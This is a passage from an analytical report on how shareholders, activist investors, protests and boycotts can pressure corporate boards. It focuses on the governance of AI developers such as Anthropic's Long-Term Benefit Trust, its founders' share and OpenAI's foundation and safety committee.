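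Starboard wanted Tripadvisor to adopt AI faster, but investors who asked companies for more oversight of AI had much less success that year. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, counted 24 shareholder proposals about AI at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most large and mid-sized US companies. Fifteen reached a vote and none passed. Proposals about AI's use of energy, water and data drew 10 to 22 per cent support, but proposals for new oversight structures generally drew no more than 4 per cent, if they reached a vote. Investors may lose even this option, because in September the US markets regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed to rescind the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents.

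### The universal proxy card

Until September 2022, each side in a US proxy fight sent shareholders a voting card that normally listed only its own candidates. Shareholders who wanted to vote for candidates from both sides had to attend the meeting and vote there. Davis Polk's *SEC mandates universal proxy cards for contested board elections* explains that each side must now list all the candidates on its card. This lets shareholders "mix and match" candidates from both sides on one card, in the words of Georgeson's *Universal proxy rules for director elections*.

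In an invented example, a company nominates A, B and C for a board with three seats, and a dissident nominates X, Y and Z. Of every 100 votes, 40 belong to loyal supporters of the board, 25 to loyal supporters of the dissident, and 35 to shareholders who want one new director and would choose A, B and X if they could.

| Candidate | Old cards, if the 35 back the board | Old cards, if the 35 back the dissident | Universal card |
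|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| C | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| X | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Y | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Z | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Winners | A, B, C | X, Y, Z | A, B, X |

The universal card lets moderate shareholders make the single change they want, where the old cards made them choose between no change and a complete takeover. It also makes C, the weakest director, easier to replace, because shareholders can now vote C out and keep C's more popular colleagues.

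Real contests have roughly followed this pattern. Two lawyers who defend companies against activists write in Diligent Market Intelligence's *Shareholder Activism Annual Review 2026* that dissidents have become slightly more likely to win a seat, usually just one. They add that nobody won a proxy fight for control of a board in the card's first three years.

### How many boards gave way in 2026

Activists won almost all of their board seats in 2026 through settlements, not shareholder votes. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026), a report by the consultancy Anteris Advisors, found that only six of 98 concluded US campaigns went to a vote and that activists gained 58 seats, 57 of them by settlement. The data firm Diligent counted 85 seats, 84 of them by settlement, according to *M&A and AI Shape Shareholder Activism in 2026* (Stoyanov, 2026). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb counted only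 25 seats, according to *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Alsheimer, Ho and Shim, 2026).

These totals differ because the three firms looked at different companies over different periods. Governance Intelligence's *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (2026) gives the limits of the Anteris sample.

| Count | Companies | Period in 2026 | Seats gained | By settlement |
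|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saffari (Anteris) | US, worth more than $250 million | 1 January to 15 June | 58 | 57 (98%) |
| Stoyanov (Diligent) | US, apparently of any size | 1 January to 30 June | 85 | 84 (99%) |
| Alsheimer and colleagues (Cleary) | Worth at least $300 million, in campaigns launched during the period | 1 January to 1 June | 25 | 24 (96%) |

Diligent's 27 extra seats probably come from smaller companies and from the second half of June. Cleary's total is low largely because it leaves out campaigns that began in 2025 and ended in 2026. Each of the three counts includes one seat decided by a vote, probably the same one. Crozier and colleagues identify a contest at the supermarket chain Ingles Markets, where the investor Summer Road got its only candidate elected.

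The number of campaigns depends even more on how they are defined. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that campaigns at Russell 3000 companies fell by three-quarters, from 376 in the first half of 2024 to 95 in the first half of 2026, while Cleary found a 12 per cent rise over the past year. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore's count includes exempt solicitations, in which a shareholder publicly urges others how to vote but doesn't collect their proxies. These made up 93 per cent of campaigns in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2026, after the regulator restricted small shareholders' use of them. Proxy contests in their data rose from 26 to 36 over the same two years.

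Most campaigns win no board seats. The 98 per cent figure describes how activists got the seats they did win, not how often boards give way. In Cleary's data, roughly 17 per cent of the campaigns launched in 2026 had won a seat by 1 June, down from 27 per cent a year earlier. Some of the rest were still running, and others sought something other than seats, such as the sale of the company. The count of six votes also includes fights over mergers. At STAAR Surgical, which makes lenses for the eye, shareholders voted down a takeover in January, and a week later the company settled with the investor who had led the opposition. The chief executive and the chair left.

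The universal card can't be the main reason for all these settlements either. In Diligent's annual figures, activists won 85 per cent of their US seats by settlement in 2021 (113 of 133), before the card existed, and 89 per cent in 2025 (163 of 183). Settling also seems to be largely a North American habit. In Asia, shareholder votes decided 87 of the 95 seats that activists gained in 2025, and in Europe 28 of 35.

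### Why boards concede before a vote

A proxy fight is expensive for both sides. The company pays lawyers, bankers and firms that solicit votes, and its directors spend months on the contest. The activist pays for its own campaign. Each side can save money by settling early on terms close to the result it expects.

This can lead a board to give up a seat that it would probably have kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activist has a 40 per cent chance of winning one seat in a vote and no chance of winning more, so it would win 0.4 seats on average. Suppose also that avoiding the fight is worth 0.7 seats to the board and 0.2 seats to the activist. The board is then better off conceding anything up to 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 seats, and the activist is better off accepting anything above 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 seats. Both should therefore agree on one seat, even though the board had a 60 per cent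 chance of keeping them all.

Uncertainty about how a vote will go makes settling even more attractive to anyone who dislikes risk. Crozier and colleagues argue that votes are now harder to predict because shareholders can choose candidates from both sides and the big investors no longer vote in predictable blocs. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage most index funds, have each split their voting teams in two. Some other investors have stopped following proxy advisers, the firms that sell voting recommendations. Crozier and colleagues work for a firm that companies hire to win votes, so they gain if companies find voting unpredictable. But lawyers who advise companies also describe a reluctance to fight. Carmen Lu, in Paul, Weiss' *Carmen Lu Discusses Q1 2026 Shareholder Activism Trends in Agenda* (2026), says that "the appetite for fights is still low" and that both sides understand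 this.

A settlement also lets directors help choose the new director and decide which of them will leave, which they cannot do after losing a vote. OpenAI's directors did much the same when they bargained over Altman's return.

Activists understand these incentives, and Saffari writes that they now often approach companies well before the nomination deadline, which lengthens the period of cost and distraction for a board that resists. The US companies in Barclays' data reached a record 52 settlements in 2025. In *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues attribute the increase to settlements reached without a prior public campaign. But boards do not always settle quickly. In Diligent's data, the average time to a settlement rose from 16.6 days in the first half of 2025 to 36 days a year later.

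The other shareholders don't vote on most settlements, so an investor with a few per cent of the shares can change a board that most shareholders would have left alone. Outsiders learn little about why the board gave way, especially when the whole campaign was private.

### ExxonMobil in 2021 and Disney in 2024

Two of the best-known recent fights did reach a vote. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, wrote publicly to the oil company's board. It argued that Exxon had spent heavily on projects with poor returns, had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, and lacked independent directors with experience elsewhere in the energy industry. It nominated four people who had such experience. In early 2021 Exxon appointed several new directors of its own choosing but rejected Engine No. 1's candidates.

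In May 2021, Exxon's shareholders elected three of the four candidates nominated by Engine No. 1. The large fund managers' votes decided the contest. BlackRock supported three of the dissident candidates, and Vanguard and State Street supported two each. Concern about climate change was one reason for the support, but Exxon had also lost more than $22 billion in 2020 and trailed its rivals for years, which made it much easier for ordinary investors to join in. Engine No. 1 won these seats before the universal proxy card existed.

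The activist at Disney was Trian, Nelson Peltz's investment firm. Trian had dropped an earlier campaign in February 2023, after Disney announced 7,000 job cuts and other savings. It returned that autumn and nominated Peltz and Jay Rasulo, a former Disney finance chief, to the board. It controlled a little under 2 per cent of the shares, including those of Ike Perlmutter, the former chairman of Marvel Entertainment. Peltz criticised Disney's weak returns and its repeated failure to find a lasting successor to its chief executive, Bob Iger. Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest proxy adviser, recommended voting for Peltz.

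Disney's shareholders re-elected all twelve directors in April 2024, and Peltz received about 31 per cent of the vote. By then the share price had risen by about a third since the start of the year, after strong results and a larger dividend. BlackRock and Vanguard backed the board. Disney also has an unusually large number of individual investors, and most of those who voted backed the board too. Most shareholders did not vote for Peltz, even though the universal proxy card let them add him alone without changing the rest of the board.

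The size of the activist's stake didn't decide these contests, since Engine No. 1 won with a far smaller stake than Trian had when it lost. Recent financial performance and the votes of the big fund managers seem to have mattered most. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that if a board holds back a product on safety grounds and the delay costs money, it will go into a shareholder vote without the good recent results that helped Disney's directors most.

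Exxon has since strengthened its board's position in another way, with a new programme that lets individual investors give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every future meeting. These investors usually side with management when they vote, but they often don't vote. They can exclude contested elections from the instruction and change their minds at any time. According to Giblin, a shareholder proposal to change the programme won almost 25 per cent support in May 2026.

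### What a fight costs directors personally

A director who loses a proxy fight loses a seat and may also find it harder to get or keep seats on other boards. This effect is hard to measure because activists pick companies that are doing badly, whose directors might have lost seats anyway. *Shareholder democracy in play* (Fos and Tsoutsoura, 2014) addresses this by comparing directors within the same company, across all proxy contests from 1996 to 2010. Many companies stagger their elections, so only some of the directors face a vote in any year. The schedule is set years before an activist arrives, so who has to stand is largely a matter of luck. Directors who were up for election lost 58 per cent more seats on other companies' boards than colleagues who weren't.

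The absolute numbers are smaller than that percentage may suggest. In *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests*, Fos summarised an earlier draft in which directors up for election lost an average of 0.65 other seats and their colleagues lost 0.44, a difference of about one seat for every five directors. Fos puts the gap at almost 60 per cent, close to the published figure, although these two averages alone imply 48 per cent.

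The damage seems to come from losing the vote. In the same draft, directors whom shareholders voted out lost an average of 0.81 other seats, while those who stood and survived lost 0.36, fewer than the colleagues who never faced a vote. The survivors may have been better directors, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. Still, it gives directors who fear defeat more reason to settle than those who are confident of winning.

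Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2016), in *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism*, studied 1,490 campaigns from 2004 to 2012, only 8 per cent of which went to a contested election. After a proxy fight, 21.4 per cent of directors had left the targeted board by the end of the following year, compared with 12.5 per cent at companies without a campaign. The rate was almost as high, at 20.7 per cent, when the activist asked for seats but never started a proxy fight. However, the directors did not lose seats on other boards, even if the activist had singled them out by name. This conflicts with the earlier result, which Gow and colleagues could not reproduce with their own data. They suspect the results differ because the two studies covered different years and counted outside seats differently.

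A shareholder campaign clearly makes directors more likely to lose the disputed seat, but it is less certain that it damages the rest of their careers.

Directors can also lose shareholder support for using their most important power, dismissing the chief executive. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2025), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, studied directors who had helped to force out a chief executive at a large or mid-sized US company between 2003 and 2017. They looked at how shareholders voted when these directors next stood for re-election at a different company. That company had played no part in the dismissal, so the votes there are a fairly clean measure of the director's reputation. The share of votes withheld rose by nearly 20 per cent relative to the average and did not fall back over the next three years. In the paper's 2021 draft, the rise was 1.20 percentage points. The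 rise was concentrated in elections where institutional investors held above-average stakes in both companies, so these voters were probably well informed about the dismissal.

Opposition had averaged about 6 per cent, so a typical director's support fell from roughly 94 per cent to 93, which is too small a drop to cost anyone a seat. Shareholders were still expressing more displeasure than they usually do after a lawsuit or a correction to the accounts. The directors involved were also more likely to leave the profession. Those who stayed mostly replaced the seats they lost, but at smaller and less prestigious companies.

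Shareholders penalized directors for only some dismissals, those in which the board had no successor in place, had supervised the chief executive poorly, acted only after results had collapsed, or removed someone in the most productive years of the job. They did not penalize directors after voluntary departures. To check whether the directors were just distracted by a crisis, von Meyerinck and colleagues looked at companies whose chief executive had died suddenly. Directors there were presumably just as busy, but the votes they received did not change.

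Earlier studies disagree about dismissals too. The 2021 draft by von Meyerinck and colleagues describes two of them. Farrell and Whidbee (2000) found that directors who stayed on after a dismissal were more likely to gain seats elsewhere, while Ellis and colleagues (2020) found that directors ended up with fewer. Both studies counted board seats, which some directors give up by choice. Measuring votes avoids that problem but reveals less about what a director loses.

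### Whether these costs are accountability

Many investors would call this accountability working as it should. They would argue that shareholders own the company, elections are the agreed procedure, and a director who supervises badly ought to find it harder to get another job. Some of the evidence supports them. Gow and colleagues found that activism made directors more likely to leave after poor performance in particular. In the dismissal study, shareholders mostly penalized boards for how they handled the dismissal, such as failing to prepare a successor, and not for the decision to dismiss. OpenAI's board in 2023, which had only an interim replacement for Altman, might have expected such a penalty at an ordinary company.

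Two points weaken the reply. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found no group of directors whose reputation improved after they forced out a chief executive, however well they handled it. Directors who doubt a chief executive therefore have a reason to wait, because they risk a penalty for handling a removal badly and can expect no reward for handling it well. Gow and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the departures they recorded were good for the companies. They also can't tell which directors left because an activist demanded it and which left because the job had become unpleasant.

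Accountability also depends on what the directors are supposed to protect. Exxon's shareholders judged their board partly on its returns, which is a fair standard for an ordinary company. But a board with a duty to the public might deserve credit for a decision that lowers returns, and shareholders who voted its members out over that decision would be penalizing them for doing their job.

None of this research covers directors of that kind. Von Meyerinck and colleagues could include only people with at least two board seats, because they needed votes from a second company. Fos and Tsoutsoura measured the loss of other directorships, which wouldn't matter to a researcher or former official who neither has nor wants any. Such a director might be harder to intimidate. In the cost model, the career part of *H*, the expected damage from holding a decision, would be close to zero.

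The rest of *H*, such as the damage a fight could do to the company, would remain. These directors may also have careers to lose, since someone who works on AI safety may depend on the same few companies and donors for a next job. No study has measured this harm to their careers.

Some evidence suggests that directors change their behaviour in anticipation of such consequences. Gow and colleagues cite research by Fos, Li and Tsoutsoura, who found that directors paid more attention to shareholders' concerns when their own elections were nearer. Those directors sat on the boards of ordinary companies, and it is unknown whether a safety-minded director with no other seats would respond to an approaching election in the same way.

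## How much power investors have over AI company boards

At most of the largest AI developers, an activist investor could not win a proxy fight even with the support of every other outside shareholder. Founders hold most of the votes at some of these companies, and a trust or foundation chooses most or all of the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft is the main exception. But investors who can't outvote a board can still pressure it through money, computing supplies and lawsuits, or by winning over the founders.

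### Who elects and removes directors

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, which give some holders far more voting power than their financial stake would. If a founder owns 13.5 per cent of a company's shares and has ten votes for each, while everyone else has one, the founder holds 61 per cent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg was in roughly this position at Meta in 2025. At Alphabet, the parent company of Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held about 52 per cent of the votes. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in 2026 in an offering that concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

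| Company | Who elects and removes directors | Could outside shareholders replace most of the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' special share normally decides the other three | No |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, chooses all of them | No |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, but two founders hold a majority of the votes | No, if the founders vote together |
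| Meta | Shareholders, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | No |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Yes |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, but Musk dominates | Almost certainly not |

Microsoft's shareholders vote on every director each year, so a campaign like the one at ExxonMobil could work there. At the other listed companies, an activist would need the support of at least one founder to win.

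### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with two special shares that separate control of the company from ownership. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and a company owned by seven co-founders holds the other. Neither share has economic value. The public could buy only a third kind, Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

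The trust's share lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, four out of seven. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees with no financial interest in it, so that they could balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. One of the trust's five seats was empty when Anthropic filed for the listing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no vote on who joins them.

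The founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, including the other three board seats. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it. Two of the seven are siblings: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they would keep this control after doing so. Their control ends once the number of founders in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days.

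Going public reduced the formal power of Anthropic's investors. Shortly before the listing, the company's charter let investors who held preferred shares elect one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The founders' share now normally decides that seat. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that two people familiar with the plan described the votes as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

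The trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling the board seats they control. Jay Kreps, one of the directors they chose, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still vacant in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, so for several months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

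### Who can change the trust's powers

The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees by amending the trust and its powers. Lawyers who helped Anthropic draft the design called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned how much the trust could achieve if the stockholders it was meant to resist could rewrite it.

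When loops examined the charter in October 2026, it contained no such override. Turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. But the agreement that governs the trust was still secret, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

The listing appears to have moved the power to overrule the trust towards the founders and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration document that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic also created a class of shares for non-founder employees. These shares carry votes on only a few matters, which probably include protecting or changing the trust. Public investors could not change the trust alone.

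This protection may be weaker than it seems. Anthropic's founders hired its employees, many of whom own stock that would lose value in a serious dispute over safety. OpenAI's board faced the same kind of alliance between a chief executive and his staff in 2023. At Anthropic, the founders and employees may be able to change the rules as well as threaten to leave.

### Why a hostile campaign would fail

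Suppose an activist wants Anthropic to release models faster and nominates three candidates for the seats that the trust does not control. The activist could win every Class A vote and still lose, because the votes carried by the founders' share adjust to always make up 50.1 per cent of the total.

Neither buying more shares nor a new share issue would raise the Class A holders' combined 49.9 per cent of the vote. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic that generally converts to Class A stock when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. An activist could gain votes by buying that stock, but the other Class A holders' share of the vote would shrink by the same amount.

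The campaign could succeed only if the founders disagree or leave. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The next table shows what would happen in each case.

| Founders' position | Activist's support among Class A votes | Activist's share of all votes | Seats won out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| United against the activist | 90% | 44.9% | 0 |
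| United against the activist | 100% | 49.9% | 0 |
| Unable to agree | 60% | 60% | 3 |
| Founders' share has ended | 60% | 60% | Up to 3, over several years |

Even three seats would leave the activist one short of a majority, as long as the trust had filled its four. The scenario in the last row would take longer because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups once the founders' share has gone, with one group up for election each year. If the three shareholder seats fall in different groups, the activist would have to win elections at three annual meetings in a row. Most large US companies have abandoned such staggered boards, and Saffari lists proposals to end them among those that won the most shareholder support in 2026.

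An activist investor might still run a campaign it was certain to lose. If 90 per cent of the Class A votes went against the founders' candidates, the embarrassment could make it harder for the company to recruit directors or raise money.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's investors have no vote on its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company but appoints and removes every director. An agreement with California's attorney general, which followed a long campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, confirms this power. The restructuring made OpenAI a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

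Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on releases.

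OpenAI's committee is harder to understand in practice than on paper, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mostly giving out grants. But she doubts that directors with both roles can ignore the money, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

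OpenAI has reduced the overlap between the two boards by keeping two of the foundation's directors off the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. The other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what the directors discuss without sharing responsibility for the company's results.

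The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the foundation's stake would be worth $260 billion, and a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation $26 billion, leaving it less to give to charity. Its directors could reasonably care about that loss even if they owned no shares, so investors' interests may influence the foundation without any investor applying pressure.

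### Shareholder proposals on AI

Investors in listed companies can also propose resolutions, but these are usually only advisory. None of the AI proposals that Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted in 2026 passed. Saffari counted 146 social and environmental proposals that year, including those on AI. All of them failed, with average support of about 10 per cent, whereas four had passed in 2025.

At companies that founders control, these totals understate support among outside shareholders. If Zuckerberg casts 61 per cent of the votes at Meta and opposes a proposal, its support can't exceed 39 per cent. The table below removes the founders' votes. The levels of support come from the 2026 totals for various AI proposals, not from particular votes at these three companies. The calculation assumes that everybody votes and that the founders vote against.

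| Support among all votes | Outside support at Microsoft | Outside support at Alphabet | Outside support at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (typical upper limit for new oversight structures) | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| 10% (low end for energy, water and data) | 10% | 21% | 26% |
| 22% (high end for energy, water and data) | 22% | 46% | 56% |

A proposal with 22 per cent of the vote at Meta would therefore have the support of most outside shareholders. The actual share in favour would be a little higher, because some outside shareholders do not vote. But a proposal for a new oversight body would fail even if Zuckerberg did not vote, because most other investors oppose it too, so founders' control can't be the main reason these particular proposals fail.

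Investors may have good reasons for voting no, such as a proposal that is badly drafted or asks for a committee that duplicates an existing one. Still, a board that refused to create an AI oversight committee in 2026 had little to fear from its shareholders. Campaigners have begun looking for other ways to penalize directors. Saffari describes a campaign at Amazon that asked shareholders to vote against directors because the company had kept a proposal off the ballot, and counts six lawsuits over such exclusions during the season.

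### What investors can do without votes

In the cost model, rules like Anthropic's reduce investors' chance of voting directors out to almost zero. They don't affect the other ways investors can penalize a decision.

The simplest way for investors to apply pressure is to refuse new money, and its effect depends on how soon the company needs more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and notes that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so a threat from one fund would hardly matter that year. But he also estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure alone. Anthropic will have to pay for these commitments from future sales or new capital, so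 a long product delay could make investors' support important again.

Some investors have written conditions into their contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A revenue target can affect safety decisions without mentioning safety. If the trust's directors held back a model for six months and sales fell short, part of the money could be at risk even if Google didn't object to the delay. The chip maker Broadcom's notes have a similar effect, because lost revenue makes the debt harder to repay. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which compounds instead of falling due in cash, so a debt of $42 billion would grow to about $54 billion in three years without repayments.

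Suppliers of computing power could do an AI company more harm than any shareholder vote could. Amazon and Google own non-voting stock in Anthropic, and both run large cloud businesses. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, yet its supply of computing gave it influence. A supplier that slowed deliveries would lose a huge customer, though, and Anthropic can buy from more than one supplier. Anthropic and Amazon have agreed to cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent, but the cap does not reduce Amazon's importance as a supplier.

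Investors can also sell their shares. A lower share price doesn't remove a director, but it makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing stock and reduces the value of employees' shares. Employees may then blame the board, as OpenAI's staff had reason to when Altman's dismissal put their share sale in doubt. Public shareholders can therefore turn staff against a decision without contacting them, though employees who believe in the decision may stay and wait for the price to recover.

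Shareholders could sue Anthropic's directors more easily once the company went public. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but only if they hold 2 per cent of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million of it, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, 2 per cent would have been worth $30 billion. Now a modest fund can bring a case. It would probably lose if the directors had no conflict of interest and informed themselves properly, because the law leaves the balancing largely to their judgement. An investor who thinks a company is taking too many risks could use the same right. Members of the public who own no shares cannot bring such a case.

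The easiest way for investors to influence a board may be to persuade the company's founders. An investor who convinces four of Anthropic's seven founders needs no other votes to choose three directors. At Meta, an investor needs to convince only Mark Zuckerberg. Large investors and suppliers meet founders regularly and can make their case in private, while a pension fund with a few thousand shares usually can't. Founder control therefore protects a board much better from public campaigns than from private ones.

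### Whether anyone can check the founders

The main objection to these structures is that they protect founders and chief executives from the people most able to restrain them. Investors sometimes ask for more caution. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the subject, as The Jerusalem Post recounts. The settlement suggests that some of the shareholders Zuckerberg could outvote had noticed a serious problem early, though it doesn't prove that their proposals would have prevented any harm.

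Anthropic's structure has similar weak points. Frazier described the choice of five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first ones. Under the registration document, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Because the trust controls most of the board, stock exchange rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The company has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, so one of the managers the board supervises helps choose candidates for it.

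Stelling and colleagues examined twelve safety frameworks written by AI companies and found that it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Anthropic's had the highest overall score, at only 34 per cent.

Anthropic replies that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that short-term investors could push it into decisions that harm the public. It told buyers that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. Its arrangement also spreads power more widely than Meta's, since no founder alone can vote the special share and the trust can replace most of the board. Defenders of founder control can also point to returns. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with dual-class shares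 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. But the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can demand extra votes, and high returns are weak evidence of whether anyone stopped a dangerous product.

The reply is fairly convincing about investors. If shareholders had the votes, most would probably use them to push for growth, judging by how little they have supported AI oversight. The reply is less convincing about founders, because it depends on the trust being willing to oppose people who helped select its first members and may be able to overrule it with the employees' help. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

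So far, the trust has only appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. It has not publicly removed one, and there is no known case of its directors blocking a release against the founders' wishes. The founders have not yet had to use their share in a contested election. OpenAI's committee has not publicly used its power to halt a model that passed the company's own tests. Zuckerberg, by contrast, uses his votes against shareholder proposals every year. The founder's power to ignore investors is therefore the one used most often, and the powers meant to restrain founders remain largely untested.

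## Protests, boycotts and online followings

Most people who object to an AI company's conduct do not sit on its board, work for it or invest in it. They can demonstrate, stop using the product or complain online. These campaigns rarely do a company much direct harm. Research covering several decades suggests that they succeed when they catch the attention of people who can do more damage, such as investors, regulators and staff.

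### What protests do to share prices

Between 1962 and 1990 the New York Times reported 342 protests against listed US companies whose daily share prices are on record. The table gives the protests' average effect, measured as the gap between how a company's shares moved and how they would normally have moved with the wider market.

| Days around the protest | All 342 protests | The 274 with no other major company news |
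|---|---|---|
| 26 | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 11 | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| 2 | −0.27% | −0.30% |

The longest period begins 20 days before the protest because investors often hear of a plan early. The right-hand column gives the fairer estimate, since it excludes protests that coincided with events such as a merger or an earnings report. In that column, share prices fall 0.4 per cent over 26 days, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day and barely distinguishable from chance.

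Shares fell by about another 0.1 percentage points for each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report of a protest. Protests about workers or consumers caused the largest falls. Companies that the newspaper had covered heavily in the previous year lost less, probably because investors already had a view of them. This should help the big AI developers, which are almost always in the news.

The size of the crowd had no clear effect, but the average protest drew only about 90 people, so the data could hardly have shown one. The best estimate was a further fall of 1.5 percentage points for every thousand protesters, with a margin of error that included zero.

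All of these protests had already appeared in a national newspaper, so they aren't evidence about the many that no reporter attended. A company's share price can also fall without its board making any concession.

### Why boycotts can work without hurting sales

Studies of boycotts come closer to measuring concessions. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* examined US boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and distinguished the damage they did to a company's share price from the press attention they attracted. Demonstrations, celebrity supporters and a well-established organisation all brought more coverage, but none affected the share price at first. The initial fall depended mostly on the target. Large companies were more vulnerable, and companies with spare resources less so. A good reputation protected a company's shares at the start but also attracted reporters, and continuing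 coverage then pushed the shares down further.

King cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. His earlier work found that companies conceded most often when the press paid close attention, especially if their reputation or sales were already declining. A later project with two colleagues followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. The companies gave in to about 22 per cent of the 210 boycotts against them, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

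Lost sales seem to explain little of why boycotts succeed. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King says in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. People keep their shopping habits even when they disapprove of a company, and many boycotters were never its customers. King found that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. That may be partly because reporters are likely to cover boycotts that already seem to be winning.

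A board may therefore worry less about the boycotters than about how other people react to the coverage. Investors may wonder whether the trouble will last, a regulator may open an inquiry, and a researcher with several job offers may choose a less controversial employer. In the earlier example, the board could withstand an online attack if nothing else changed. If the attack also raises the chance of mass resignations from 20 to 45 per cent, *H* reaches 41.5 points, more than the 40 the board can bear, and the board gives way.

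Campaigns can also lead companies to create new oversight bodies. Among the 300 companies, the share with a committee on social responsibility rose from about 13 to 28 per cent, and the companies that activists targeted most were also the most likely to make such changes. Kellogg Insight reports that the committees usually became permanent and that companies often hired former activists to write their social responsibility reports. But the company decides what such a committee may do, as Google did with its advisory council.

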